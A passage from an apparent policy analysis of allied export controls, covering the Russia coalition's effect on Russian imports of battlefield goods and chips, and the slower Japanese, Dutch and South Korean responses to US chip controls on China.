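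It is less clear exactly what Seoul feared. The exemption let Seoul decide on exports again, but it did not save the Russian market for Korean chips, because Seoul now had to restrict those sales itself. When it widened its controls in 2023, for example, Korean officials could still consider exports under existing contracts or to wholly owned Korean subsidiaries. The government also did not expect the exemption to spare companies all losses. On 4 March, the day the exemption took effect, Seoul launched a 2 trillion won emergency finance programme for affected firms, according to Kim's *Export Controls on '57 Non-Strategic Items' to Russia and Belarus*.

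For South Korea, embarrassment may have mattered as much as licensing. The US list was public, and Asia Economy's *Government* reported that South Korea's absence from it brought criticism at home, during a presidential election campaign, that the government had been passive. The conservative newspaper Chosun Ilbo, cited by Hess and Hong, accused South Korea of being the only US ally to stall on sanctions. This was unfair, since Turkey, a NATO member, was not on the list and never joined it. But South Korea depends on American protection against the North, so its absence from a list of US partners was awkward regardless of the effect on exporters.

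Hess and Hong say domestic politics played a key role in the change from 2014. But a change of government cannot explain the decision in March, because the more pro-American Yoon Suk Yeol took office only in May. The same government that hesitated on 28 February accepted the US condition a few days later.

The exemption explains only part of what Seoul did. On the day of the invasion, Moon promised to join the sanctions. On 28 February his government agreed to help exclude Russian banks from SWIFT, the international payment messaging network, and on 7 March, after securing the exemption, it announced a halt to transactions with Russia's central bank. The foreign-product rules did not cover banking. The exemption probably determined how soon and how fully South Korea matched the US export controls, but the country had already decided to take part in sanctions for other reasons.

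The same pressure had less effect elsewhere. Singapore's electronics industry was also exposed to the rules, but its government kept to the narrower controls it had chosen in the first days of the war. Taiwan had at least as much at stake in chips as South Korea, but didn't adopt its first new controls until April. Kendler said on 30 March that TSMC, Taiwan's largest chipmaker, had already left the Russian market, cutting off a Moscow firm's supply of the Elbrus processors used in Russian military and intelligence systems. The US rules or TSMC's own caution had therefore restricted some chip supplies to Russia before Taiwan's new controls did.

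## What the coalition's controls did to Russia's imports

The coalition was formed to deprive Russia of technology, with mixed results. Direct sales of controlled goods from member countries largely stopped, but Russia kept buying many of the same goods through countries that had not joined, above all China, usually at higher prices. Proposals for allied controls on China often use the coalition as a model because so many governments joined it so quickly.

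The first US figures, reported a year into the war in *Remarks by Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2023), showed that worldwide exports to Russia of goods under coalition controls had fallen by 48 percent, or $32.1 billion. Direct exports from the coalition had fallen by 72 percent, or $30.2 billion. The two dollar amounts are almost equal, so non-members as a group had not replaced the lost coalition sales. But these totals included vehicles, railway freight cars and oil drilling platforms as well as chips, and they did not show a recovery that had begun in the second half of 2022.

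### The fall and the recovery

*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) traced that recovery through records of individual Russian import transactions. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) produced the study with the International Working Group on Russian Sanctions, a panel of experts that consults the Ukrainian government. Both want tighter enforcement, which gives them a reason to stress gaps in the controls.

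The researchers followed two sets of goods. "Battlefield goods" are 45 customs codes that coalition governments had singled out as especially important to Russia's weapons. "Critical components" are 485 narrower codes that the researchers selected themselves. They left out some mostly civilian products, such as smartphones, but added others, such as car parts.

| Period | Battlefield goods, monthly average | Change from baseline | Critical components, monthly average | Change from baseline |
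|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 (baseline) | $1.04 billion | | $3.21 billion | |
| March to July 2022 | $0.57 billion | −45.5% | $1.69 billion | −47.4% |
| August to December 2022 | $1.04 billion | about 0 | $2.41 billion | −25% |
| January to October 2023 | $0.93 billion | −10.0% | $2.29 billion | −28.8% |

Imports of battlefield goods were back at their pre-war average within six months. The 10 percent fall in 2023 probably overstates the controls' effect, because the pre-war baseline includes the last quarter of 2021, when Russia was stockpiling and imported $1.59 billion of these goods a month. Without that quarter, the baseline drops to about $890 million a month, slightly less than the study's figure of $932 million for 2023. The study also gives a total of $8.77 billion for the first ten months of 2023, which works out to $877 million a month. On either figure,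 Russia was spending about as much on battlefield goods as it had in an ordinary month before the war. Imports of critical components recovered less, and in 2023 were still about a fifth below the baseline even without the stockpiling quarter.

More recent estimates show a much larger fall, but they rest on different data. Russia no longer publishes detailed customs figures, and the unofficial records are incomplete after 2023, so *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) adds up what other countries report selling to Russia. It finds that imports under 50 priority codes were down by more than half for an extended period, but warns that this method misses part of the trade. The United Arab Emirates reports no figures by product, governments under Western pressure have a reason to hide sales, and reported exports are well below what Russian customs records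 show. The true fall is therefore probably smaller than half, and the two studies together do not show that the controls became more effective after 2023.

### Supply through non-members

Before the war, coalition countries supplied more than half of Russia's imports of the priority goods. Exports from Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland fell steeply as soon as the controls began. The July edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) shows that South Korea and Taiwan reported meaningful sales until early 2023. Both governments widened their controls well beyond their 2022 measures around that time. China's share of Russia's imports of these goods rose from 25–30 percent before the war to 75–85 percent.

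Many of the goods still came from Western companies. Bilousova and colleagues recorded where each product's maker had its headquarters, where the factory was, who made the final sale to Russia and where the shipment left from. The table gives the shares of battlefield goods by value for January to October 2023. The researchers count Singapore as a coalition member.

| Stage | Coalition countries | Largest non-members |
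|---|---|---|
| Maker's headquarters | 43.9% | China 41.0% |
| Factory | 20.9% | China 63.1%, Malaysia 5.8% |
| Final seller | 9.7% | China 38.0%, Hong Kong 30.9%, Turkey 6.9%, UAE 3.3% |
| Place of dispatch | 4.8% | China 53.2%, Hong Kong 22.7%, Turkey 5.3%, UAE 5.0% |

If an American company makes a chip in Malaysia and sells it to a distributor in Hong Kong that resells it to Russia, the chip never passes a coalition customs office. About 27 percent of the battlefield goods came from coalition companies' production in non-member countries, two-thirds of it in China. The US foreign direct product rules apply to many such goods, and the researchers urged the other members to give their own laws the same reach.

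Russia replaced bearings and optical components more easily than integrated circuits. It turned to Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand for the bearings and optical components, and Risinger and colleagues think these imports probably fell little. Hong Kong became the largest source of integrated circuits, but its sales barely made up for the loss of Dutch suppliers alone, and some of those sales were probably Western chips resold at a markup. A coalition that left out large economies could still restrict goods that only its members made well.

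The coalition's own controls on machine tools also had gaps. Russian arms factories use computer-controlled (CNC) machines to shape products such as missile casings and aircraft parts. Bilousova and colleagues examined 38 important makers of these machines and found that Russia's monthly imports in 2023 were 88 percent above the pre-war level. Companies from coalition countries made nearly all the machines and spare parts, and more than a fifth of the shipments by value left directly from coalition territory. The EU extended its restrictions on such machines and parts in December 2023, 22 months into the war, and the researchers were still urging South Korea to adopt comprehensive restrictions.

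The United States had some success in pressing non-members directly. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. India's exports to Russia of discrete electronic components, navigation equipment and similar goods jumped in 2024, reaching $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. US Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo had reportedly written to India's banking association in July to warn its members, and Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the threat of sanctions. China remained by far the largest supplier.

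### The Common High Priority List

The coalition adapted mainly by creating a shared list of the goods Russia most needed for its weapons. The EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States maintain this Common High Priority List. It identifies products by the six-digit customs codes used around the world, whereas ordinary control lists describe technical characteristics that a freight forwarder or a bank cannot easily check. A bank in Turkey can compare the code on an invoice with the list without knowing anything about chip design. BIS's *Russia Export Controls Communique* (2024) presents the list as an aid to companies and other countries, so it suits trade that passes through countries outside the coalition.

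In July 2023 BIS published a version with 38 items in four tiers, as reported in a trade newsletter article, WTTL's *BIS*. By September the list had 45 codes. In February 2024 the partners added five more for CNC machines, which a notice to British exporters, the UK government's *Update to the Common High Priority List*, described as crucial to making and maintaining military equipment. The 50 codes now fall into six groups:

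| Tier | Goods |
|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits, which Russia needs for guided weapons and cannot make for itself |
| 2 | Wireless communications, satellite navigation and passive electronic components |
| 3.A | Discrete electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras |
| 3.B | Bearings, optical components and other mechanical parts |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics |
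| 4.B | CNC machine tools and their components |

The list also gave the partners a shared basis for enforcement. By February 2024 the United States had put more than 200 companies outside Russia on the Entity List for passing US or allied goods to Russia. In September 2024 the G7 governments issued their first joint guidance on Russian evasion, with warning signs for companies that trade in the listed goods, according to the law firm BakerHostetler.

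Its weakness is that a six-digit code covers a great deal of ordinary trade. One code covers most network equipment, and another covers most processors. The coalition sells so many of these goods to Hong Kong, the UAE and Turkey that Risinger and Hilgenstock could not tell how much of any increase in sales went on to Russia.

### What Russia paid

Import values can understate a fall in quantity if prices rise. If Russia paid 50 percent more per item than before the war, a 10 percent fall in spending would mean 40 percent fewer items.

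Bilousova and colleagues had quantity data for most of Russia's imports of chips made by two American companies, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments, whose products are found in almost every type of Russian weapon. Prices had risen to about 2.2 times their earlier level for Analog Devices and 2.6 times for Texas Instruments. Russia was spending more on both companies' chips than before the war but receiving fewer from Texas Instruments. Shipments often passed through as many as five intermediaries, each of which took a margin. The researchers also allowed for a general rise in chip prices and for Russia buying more advanced models.

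China charged Russia especially high prices. Risinger and Hilgenstock found that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for the priority goods, a premium of about 300 percent. When they compared Russia's purchases from all suppliers with world prices, the premium was much smaller, below 50 percent for most of the war and apparently falling in recent months. They caution that the results depend heavily on method and that Russia already paid China more than other buyers did in 2021. A separate study by a Bank of Finland research institute, as reported in Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, found that prices of goods shipped from China to Russia rose by 87 percent on average between 2021 and 2024, while prices of similar goods sold elsewhere rose by 9 percent.

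### Whether the controls slowed Russia

The coalition's governments claim a limited success. In February 2024 BIS acknowledged that the controls had not stopped Russia but said they had "slowed its progress" and that Russia was paying more for technology below the level it wanted. In a Federal News Network interview that year, *This fed is helping stop weapons from going towards Russia's war efforts*, Matthew Borman, the BIS official who had negotiated in Brussels before the invasion, said that components were costing Russia more and taking longer to obtain.

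The price data support the claim about cost, but the claim about quality is weaker. Ukrainian specialists who dismantle captured weapons saw no clear sign in 2023 that Russia was replacing advanced Western parts with Russian or Chinese ones. By then, Ukraine's corruption prevention agency had catalogued about 2,800 foreign components, 95 percent of them from companies based in coalition countries and only 4 percent from Chinese companies.

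Critics point to Russia's rising weapons output. Missile production grew from about 50 a month in 2022 to 115 by the end of 2023, according to Ukrainian government estimates cited by Bilousova and colleagues. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in The Cipher Brief's *Russia's war economy lifeline* that evasion of the controls had helped Russia raise production of missiles and other weapons further than Western governments first expected.

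Foreign parts were still reaching Russian weapons factories in 2026. On 12 August Ukraine shot down a jet-powered Geran-4 drone that contained at least 98 foreign components, 76 of them from US companies. Ukrainian military intelligence found timing chips with an American maker's markings and date codes as recent as March 2026, according to *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) by YAC News, a small outlet summarising reporting by the Kyiv Independent. The newest of these chips had reached a Russian factory within five months. In the older Geran-2, by contrast, Chinese parts made up 65 percent of the foreign electronics by May 2026. Such finds show that parts get through, but not how many more Russia wanted and failed to buy.

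Trade data have the same limitation. They show the month in which imports changed and whether goods were sold directly or through third countries. But Western companies also left Russia by choice or out of caution, and the data don't separate the effect of those decisions from the effect of the law. Nor do they distinguish a processor for a missile from one for an office computer. The hardest problem is that Russia's arms industry was expanding and needed more components, so it could have faced a shortage even if imports held steady.

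The evidence is strongest that the controls disrupted Russia's imports in the spring and summer of 2022 and raised their cost after that. There is some sign that they also restricted imports later. Imports from more than 250 companies whose products had repeatedly appeared in Russian weapons fell during 2023, and by July to October they were 40 percent below the pre-war level. But average monthly imports of these companies' chips were still a third higher in 2023 than before the war. It is much less certain that the controls reduced the number of weapons Russia built.

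### The coalition in late 2026

The controls have remained in place since the US administration changed in January 2025. Mondaq's *Current state of US export controls* (2025), a survey dated December 2025, still described licence requirements for Russia and Belarus. But the United States and the EU no longer tighten the controls together, as they did on the first anniversary of the invasion, when they, Japan and the United Kingdom all announced new controls at almost the same time.

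In April 2026 the EU expanded its export controls and brought its rules on Belarus closer to those on Russia, according to Covington's *EU adopts additional sanctions against Russia and Belarus* (2026). The Council of the European Union (2026) also placed 60 more organisations under tighter export restrictions for supporting Russia's arms industry. Britain introduced new end-use controls the same month. On 12 October EU foreign ministers added about 1,600 people and organisations to the sanctions list, the list's largest expansion during the war. More than half of those added had ties to ballistic missile production, according to Meduza's *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia* (2026).

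Four days later, President Trump waived key sanctions and tariffs under a Russia law he had signed in September (Singh and Ward, 2026, *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect*). MLex's *US hits the brakes on Russia sanctions law, waiving tariffs, enforcement* lists measures including a 500 percent tariff on Russian goods and sanctions on Russian leaders and banks, but no export controls.

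US export controls have weakened mainly through lack of enforcement and updating. In September 2025 BIS added 32 organisations to the Entity List, some of them for sending priority goods to Russia. These were the Trump administration's first Russia-related additions, according to Mondaq's *BIS announces addition of 32 entities to the Entity List*. BIS made no additions of any kind in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026). The seven companies it added in November were listed over the diversion of advanced computing chips.

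In September 2025 BIS adopted a rule extending the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, to make the list harder to evade. It suspended the rule that November, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Penalties have also been small. From January 2025 to November 2026 BIS fined six companies a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia, according to a law firm's count cited by YAC News. In the same period it fined one company, the toolmaker Applied Materials, $252 million over exports to China.

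It is less clear how often the partner governments still meet. The four that maintain the Common High Priority List met regularly in the first two years of the war, including in Tokyo in February 2024. In September 2026 more than 60 representatives of 22 countries and the EU discussed technology supplies to Russia's arms industry, among other subjects, at a forum in Kyiv that KSE Institute (2026) helped to organise. They did not negotiate common rules there. The list is still in use, and BIS cited it when adding to the Entity List in September 2025.

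## Chip controls on China: the United States first, Japan and the Netherlands later

On 7 October 2022, seven months after its first controls on Russia, BIS restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the tools and expertise for making them. No ally had agreed to do the same. Japan introduced controls in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2023, and both covered less than the American ones. Within seven weeks of the US rule on Russia, 37 governments had committed to matching controls.

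### What the October 2022 rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) justified the rule by citing the Chinese state's use of advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military planning, and carry out mass surveillance. Allen and Goldston (2025) write in the CSIS report *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export* that earlier US controls had for years blocked sales of the best chips to openly military customers, while commercial customers in China could buy the same chips and shell companies passed them on. The new rule applied to all of China.

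BIS added high-performance chips, and computers containing them, to the US control list. Exporters now needed a licence to send them to China, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. Two new foreign direct product rules extended the licence requirement to goods made abroad. One covered the listed chips and computers, and the other covered a wider range of goods going into Chinese supercomputers. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 million billion double-precision calculations a second within 41,600 cubic feet. It also wrote a foreign-product rule for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

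Like the Huawei rules, these rules could stop a factory in Taiwan or South Korea from supplying China, even without its government's agreement. BIS did not offer allies an exemption like the one it had given them under the Russia controls, though it did offer one for chipmaking tools in December 2024.

BIS used three kinds of control on chipmaking. It listed certain advanced tools. It required a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the seller knew it would help make chips at a Chinese plant producing advanced ones. It also required a licence for goods for Chinese companies that build chipmaking tools. Allen and Goldston give the thresholds for advanced chips as processors of 16 nanometres or below, working-memory chips (DRAM) of 18 nanometres or below, and storage chips (NAND) with at least 128 layers.

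The third control required "US persons", meaning American companies as well as individuals, to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even if the product involved was wholly foreign. Support included shipping a machine, arranging its shipment and servicing it. US law already restricted such support for weapons of mass destruction, and BIS now held that advanced chip production could contribute to them.

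The control on US persons also shows where American jurisdiction ended. It covered foreign tools that met the US technical description but were "not subject to" US export rules, so BIS knew that such tools existed. If a Dutch or Japanese company sold one to China and used no American staff to sell, ship or service it, this part of the rule did not apply. Washington could restrict foreign chips largely alone, but to restrict some foreign tools it needed the cooperation of the government of the country that made them.

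The controls on tools took effect on 7 October, those on US persons on 12 October and the foreign-product rules on 21 October. BIS made some allowance for foreign business by considering applications case by case for plants in China owned by companies from the United States or certain friendly countries. Until 7 April 2023, it also let companies keep using Chinese sites to assemble and test controlled chips for customers elsewhere. BIS expected 1,700 more licence applications a year, including 1,600 for chips and computers and only 50 for the listed tools.

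### Why Washington acted first

A US official told Reuters at the time that the controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". The Russia coalition was by then more than seven months old, and BIS had built it by negotiating before it published anything.

Gregory Allen of CSIS gives two reasons for the reversed order. Long negotiations would have given Chinese firms time to stockpile, and by restricting American companies first, Washington could show its allies that it was willing to bear costs itself. BIS gave a reason similar to the first when it skipped the usual public comment period for controls on emerging technologies, citing an "urgent need" to counter China's actions.

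The fear of stockpiling was reasonable. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly trained a model it released in May 2024 on Nvidia A100 chips bought before the rule took effect. But acting quickly could prevent stockpiling only of products the United States could restrict alone. Chinese buyers could still order Dutch and Japanese tools for most of the following year, and they had clear notice that those tools might be restricted next. The first rule also let Nvidia sell China slightly slower chips that BIS later judged "nearly comparable" for training AI models. DeepSeek used one of them, the H800, for its better-known R1 model. BIS restricted those chips in October 2023.

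The controls cost American companies business, since they stopped selling first while their Japanese and Dutch competitors carried on. In a comment to BIS that Casey quotes, the trade association SEMI pointed out that three of the world's five largest toolmakers were American. It warned that they could lose their lead without equivalent controls elsewhere, because sales of older equipment paid for their research. In the Russian case, by contrast, the United States had asked Europeans to give up far more trade than it was giving up itself.

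It is harder to tell whether this example persuaded anyone. In *Choking on Export Controls?*, Kilcrease (2025) credited the later agreement with Japan and the Netherlands to persistent diplomacy, detailed technical consultations and a clear national security case. She also thought close cooperation on Russia had built goodwill that was hard to measure but "not trivial". If so, the coalition against Russia helped bring about the chip agreement, although the agreement still took a long time.

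### From the January understanding to rules in force

The Netherlands had restricted chipmaking tools for China once before. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the patterns of the most advanced chips. In 2019 the first Trump administration reportedly persuaded Dutch leaders to restrict exports of these machines by showing them classified intelligence on the dangers of China acquiring the technology. In 2022 Chinese chipmakers could still buy the next most capable machines, known as DUV immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light passing through water.

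In January 2023 the United States acknowledged that it had reached a deal on chipmaking tools with Japan and the Netherlands. The three governments did not publish the terms, and as of September 2023, according to Casey, neither the Japanese nor the Dutch government had explicitly acknowledged coordinating with the United States. The deal's requirements therefore have to be inferred from the rules that followed.

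The Dutch minister for foreign trade, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced planned controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March, and Japan announced plans to control 23 types of tool the same month. Japan's controls took effect in July. The Dutch government published its order on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September, according to *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). The table shows the number of days from each US rule to the allied controls.

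| Controls | US rule | Allied controls in force | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea on Russia, 57 further items | 24 February 2022 | 26 March 2022 | 30 |
| All 33 partners on Russia, as Kendler described them | 24 February 2022 | By 30 March 2022 | 34 at most |
| Japan, chipmaking tools | 7 October 2022 | July 2023 | 267 to 297 |
| Netherlands, chipmaking tools | 7 October 2022 | 1 September 2023 | 329 |

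The Dutch took almost ten times as long as the slowest partner in Kendler's account of the Russia controls, and Japan took at least eight times as long, rounded to a whole number. South Korea's 30 days is a more reliable figure than Kendler's count, and using it makes the contrast slightly larger.

The figures for the Russia controls leave out the weeks of negotiation before the invasion, which makes that coalition look faster than it was. Counting the China controls from the January understanding removes most of this advantage. Even then, at least 213 days passed before the Dutch controls applied and at least 151 before Japan's, so the late agreement explains only part of the delay.

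The Dutch controls took effect 329 days after the American ones. Schreinemacher's letter came after 152 days. The government took another 114 days to publish the order and then gave companies 63 days' notice. She said this would give them the time they needed to adapt. The notice also followed a Dutch practice of leaving a minimum period between publishing a rule and applying it. The practice was not binding, as the government showed in 2024 when it put an extension of the same order into force overnight.

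### What the first Dutch order covered

The order appeared in the Dutch government gazette as *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023). It covered lithography machines, the protective films used in EUV machines, equipment for making those films, and three kinds of equipment for depositing thin layers of material on silicon wafers. It also covered specially designed parts and the software and technology needed to develop, produce or use the equipment.

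The order identifies immersion machines by two measurements. One is the smallest feature a machine can print, which must be 45 nanometres or less. The order defines this as a quarter of the light's wavelength divided by the lens's numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can handle. At the usual wavelength of 193 nanometres, the numerical aperture must be at least 1.07. A lens working in air cannot have a numerical aperture above 1, so only immersion machines qualify.

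The other measurement is overlay, the accuracy with which a machine lines up a new pattern with one already on the wafer. The 2023 order required a Dutch licence for immersion machines only if they were accurate to within 1.50 nanometres. The government expected companies to file 24 applications at first and 20 a year afterwards, and noted that the order affected a small part of their product range.

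### What China bought in the meantime

China's imports of chipmaking tools rose 72 percent, from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data cited by Allen and Goldston. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. Both governments had announced their controls by then, but the Dutch controls were not yet in force and the Japanese ones applied for at most part of the period.

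Allen and Goldston attribute the rise to "a massive stockpiling effort" that the delay made possible. The timing fits, but stockpiling is probably not the whole explanation. The figures cover only two months, and they include tools of every kind, so they do not show how much China spent on lithography machines. Chinese companies were also expanding production of the older chips used in cars and refrigerators, and would have bought some of this equipment anyway. The US rule may also have led them to buy Dutch and Japanese tools instead of American ones.

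Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* describes a rush for the older immersion machines in particular, which the Dutch order left out. Chinese chipmakers then used them for multi-patterning, which builds up one layer of a chip's pattern in several passes. This can print finer details than a single pass, as long as each pass lines up closely with the last. An immersion machine that misses the 1.50-nanometre limit can still be accurate enough to make chips more advanced than it was designed for. The harm to the United States from waiting therefore outlasts the gap, because a machine bought during that time can produce chips for years.

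### The extensions of 2024 and 2025

The Dutch government began controlling exports of the older immersion machines on 7 September 2024, 701 days after the first US rule. The amendment, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2024), added machines with an overlay of more than 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. It took effect the day after publication, which the government said would limit the harm to industry. The short notice also left buyers no time for another rush of orders. The government expected nine licence applications at first and five a year after that.

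The Dutch government published a longer list on 15 January 2025, effective 1 April, in another *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (Staatscourant, 2025). It added more deposition tools, equipment for cleaning wafers, systems that find defects or measure how well patterns line up, and software for designing the masks that carry a chip's pattern. Another new entry covers equipment that raises the output of a controlled lithography machine by at least 1 percent, so a Chinese chipmaker that already has such a machine now needs a Dutch licence to buy that kind of upgrade from the Netherlands.

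The United States tightened its controls on chipmaking tools on 2 December 2024. The Dutch list of January 2025 came 44 days later and took effect 120 days after the US change. If the list was a response, the Dutch had become much faster at following US controls. The Dutch government described it as an update based on the latest technical knowledge.

Japan widened its controls over the same period. In September 2024 it restricted scanning electron microscopes and technology for a new transistor design called gate-all-around. On 17 January 2025, two days after the Dutch announcement, its trade ministry said it intended to add 21 more items, including advanced chipmaking tools. Despite the earlier controls, China still bought around half of the chipmaking equipment that Japan sold in the first three quarters of 2024.

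### Where the allied controls are narrower

The table compares the three systems. Most of the entries for Japan and the Netherlands come from Allen and Goldston's survey of early 2025.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main items | AI chips, computers containing them, chipmaking tools | Chipmaking tools, related software and technology | Chipmaking tools, 23 types at first |
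| China named | Yes | No | No |
| Controls on particular buyers | Entity List, including Chinese chip and AI companies | None, except through sanctions | A list for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| Otherwise unlisted goods for advanced chip plants in China | Licence needed | No specific control | No specific control |
| Help from the country's own citizens | Licence needed for advanced chip production in China | No specific control | No specific control |
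| Licence decisions | Presumption of denial for most applications | Case by case | Reportedly no presumption of denial |

The allies' lack of controls on advanced chips is the least important gap. In early 2025, no ally had a China-wide control on these chips, with the partial exception of Taiwan, but US foreign-product rules already covered chips made with American technology. Gaps in the controls on chipmaking tools matter more, because Dutch and Japanese laws were supposed to cover tools that American law did not.

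Neither ally names China in its rules. The Dutch order requires a licence for exports to any destination outside the EU, so a sale to the United States formally needs one too. Schreinemacher described Dutch export policy as "country-neutral" in April 2023. Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, likewise said that his government did not have one particular country in mind. This neutrality is partly formal, since Dutch applicants must state the destination and the final user, and officials can treat China differently when they decide. Because the rules are neutral, an outsider cannot tell from them what China may buy.

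The allies' lack of controls on particular buyers is a larger difference. The EU and its members have to use sanctions to restrict named organisations. Japan keeps a list, to which it added 42 entries in January 2025, but the list is limited to weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses. No ally had publicly restricted sales to particular Chinese chip or AI companies when Allen and Goldston wrote. By contrast, Japan had named 130 Russian organisations within a month of the invasion. Without similar restrictions on Chinese companies, a Japanese toolmaker can sell uncontrolled equipment to a Chinese chipmaker that an American competitor is not allowed to supply.

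### Servicing and relocated production

Chipmaking tools need spare parts, software updates and visits from specialist engineers, so a government can also limit China's use of machines it already has by restricting these services. The United States requires its citizens and companies to obtain a licence to provide them. Japan and the Netherlands restrict services only for weapons of mass destruction and, in the Dutch case, certain military uses. They do not share the American view that helping to make advanced chips could count as support for weapons of mass destruction. According to Kilcrease, the two countries never matched some US controls; for example, they did not ban their citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip plants.

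The Dutch government still has a good deal of influence over servicing, because its order requires ASML to get a licence before sending China specially designed parts or the technology for using a machine. The government reportedly declined to renew the company's licence to service and supply parts for some systems already there. It is harder to stop an engineer from servicing a machine using only uncontrolled parts and knowledge.

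Allen and Goldston also worry that companies could avoid a national control by moving production abroad. In their example, Japan began requiring individual licences in July 2019 for several chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese firms responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, where the Japanese rule did not apply. The United States could have used its foreign-product rule in such a case, but Japan has no equivalent.

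This risk is probably smaller for lithography machines, which are far harder than chemicals to produce in a new place. The Dutch order also covers the technology needed to produce them, so ASML would need a licence to transfer that technology before it could set up production outside the EU. The risk is more worrying for simple components, which other factories could make with less help.

### Licensing and its purpose

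A US licence requirement for these goods is almost a ban, because BIS applies a presumption of denial. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply such a presumption. The Dutch order doesn't contain one either, and only requires exporters to apply to the minister for a licence. Just Security describes the 2023 deal as "a countrywide ban" on the most advanced immersion machines, but the order has that effect only if the minister refuses every application for China. The minister can change course without changing the law, and can approve sales to some Chinese plants while refusing others.

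The published reasons for the controls also differ. BIS wrote that China's ability to make its own advanced chips would be contrary to US national security. The Dutch government said in 2023 that such chips could contribute crucially to advanced weapons, so it needed to check in advance who would use the equipment and for what. It also mentioned wider, long-term risks to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. A government that wants to keep chips out of weapons can approve sales to buyers it trusts, whereas preventing China from building an advanced chip industry is a reason to refuse nearly everyone. That trust may be hard to justify, however, when civilian companies also supply the armed forces.

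These differences put American firms at a disadvantage. Kevin Wolf, the former head of US export administration, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that Japanese and Dutch companies would still be able to sell China goods and services that their American competitors could not. Neither ally had announced its rules yet, so he was describing the expected terms. The later extensions narrowed the gap in equipment controls, but not in controls on buyers and services.

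### The Dutch rules in late 2026

The main change since early 2025 has been the transfer of many controls from Dutch to EU law. When the European Commission expanded the EU's common control list in September 2025, it included much of the equipment that the Netherlands already controlled. *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Staatscourant, 2025) then removed those entries from the Dutch national list, effective 15 November 2025. Immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less are now on the EU list. Older machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres remain on the Dutch list, along with most of the tools added to it in 2025.

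All 27 EU members must therefore require licences for the most advanced immersion machines. More governments now have matching rules, but this changes little in practice for lithography, because ASML exports from the Netherlands and already needed a licence. The change may matter more for other tools on the EU list, which companies elsewhere in Europe could make. Each government still decides on the applications it receives, and EU law does not oblige it to refuse any.

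The Dutch government has resisted going much further at American direction. In November 2026 it rejected the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress meant to force closer alignment, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). The foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the proposed restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*, 2026).

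## South Korea, Taiwan and Germany: one policy for Russia, another for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives South Korea, Taiwan and Germany full exemptions from its foreign direct product rules for Russia because all three committed to matching controls. All three are also major suppliers to the chip industry. South Korea leads the world in memory chips, Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors, and German companies build the optics and lasers inside ASML's best machines. Yet none joined Japan and the Netherlands in the 2023 deal on chipmaking tools for China. Each government handled Russia and China with the same ministries, customs officers and dependence on Washington, so comparing its two policies can rule out some explanations for the difference.

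### South Korea's missing controls

In 2022 about 60 percent of South Korea's chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to customers in China. Allen and Goldston note that some of these customers were companies such as Apple that only assemble their products there. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean companies that dominate the memory market, also make chips in China. They invested more than $20 billion in 2020 and 2021 to buy or build facilities in Xi'an and Dalian.

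South Korea's control list for dual-use items follows the lists of the four multilateral regimes. Its list of restricted buyers contains only those under UN Security Council sanctions, and its end-use rules concern weapons of mass destruction. None of these controls specifically targets Chinese chipmakers. According to Allen and Goldston, as of March 2025 the government had not restricted any advanced semiconductor technology beyond what the regimes covered.

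The law may have been part of the reason. Until August 2024 the Foreign Trade Act tied licence requirements to the regimes, which add items only by consensus. An amendment that month added the words "or the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", so the trade ministry can now adopt controls agreed by a smaller group of countries. The old wording cannot have been much of an obstacle, though, because the ministry had by then restricted 798 items for Russia that it classed as non-strategic. Seven months after the amendment, it had not used the new power for chips.

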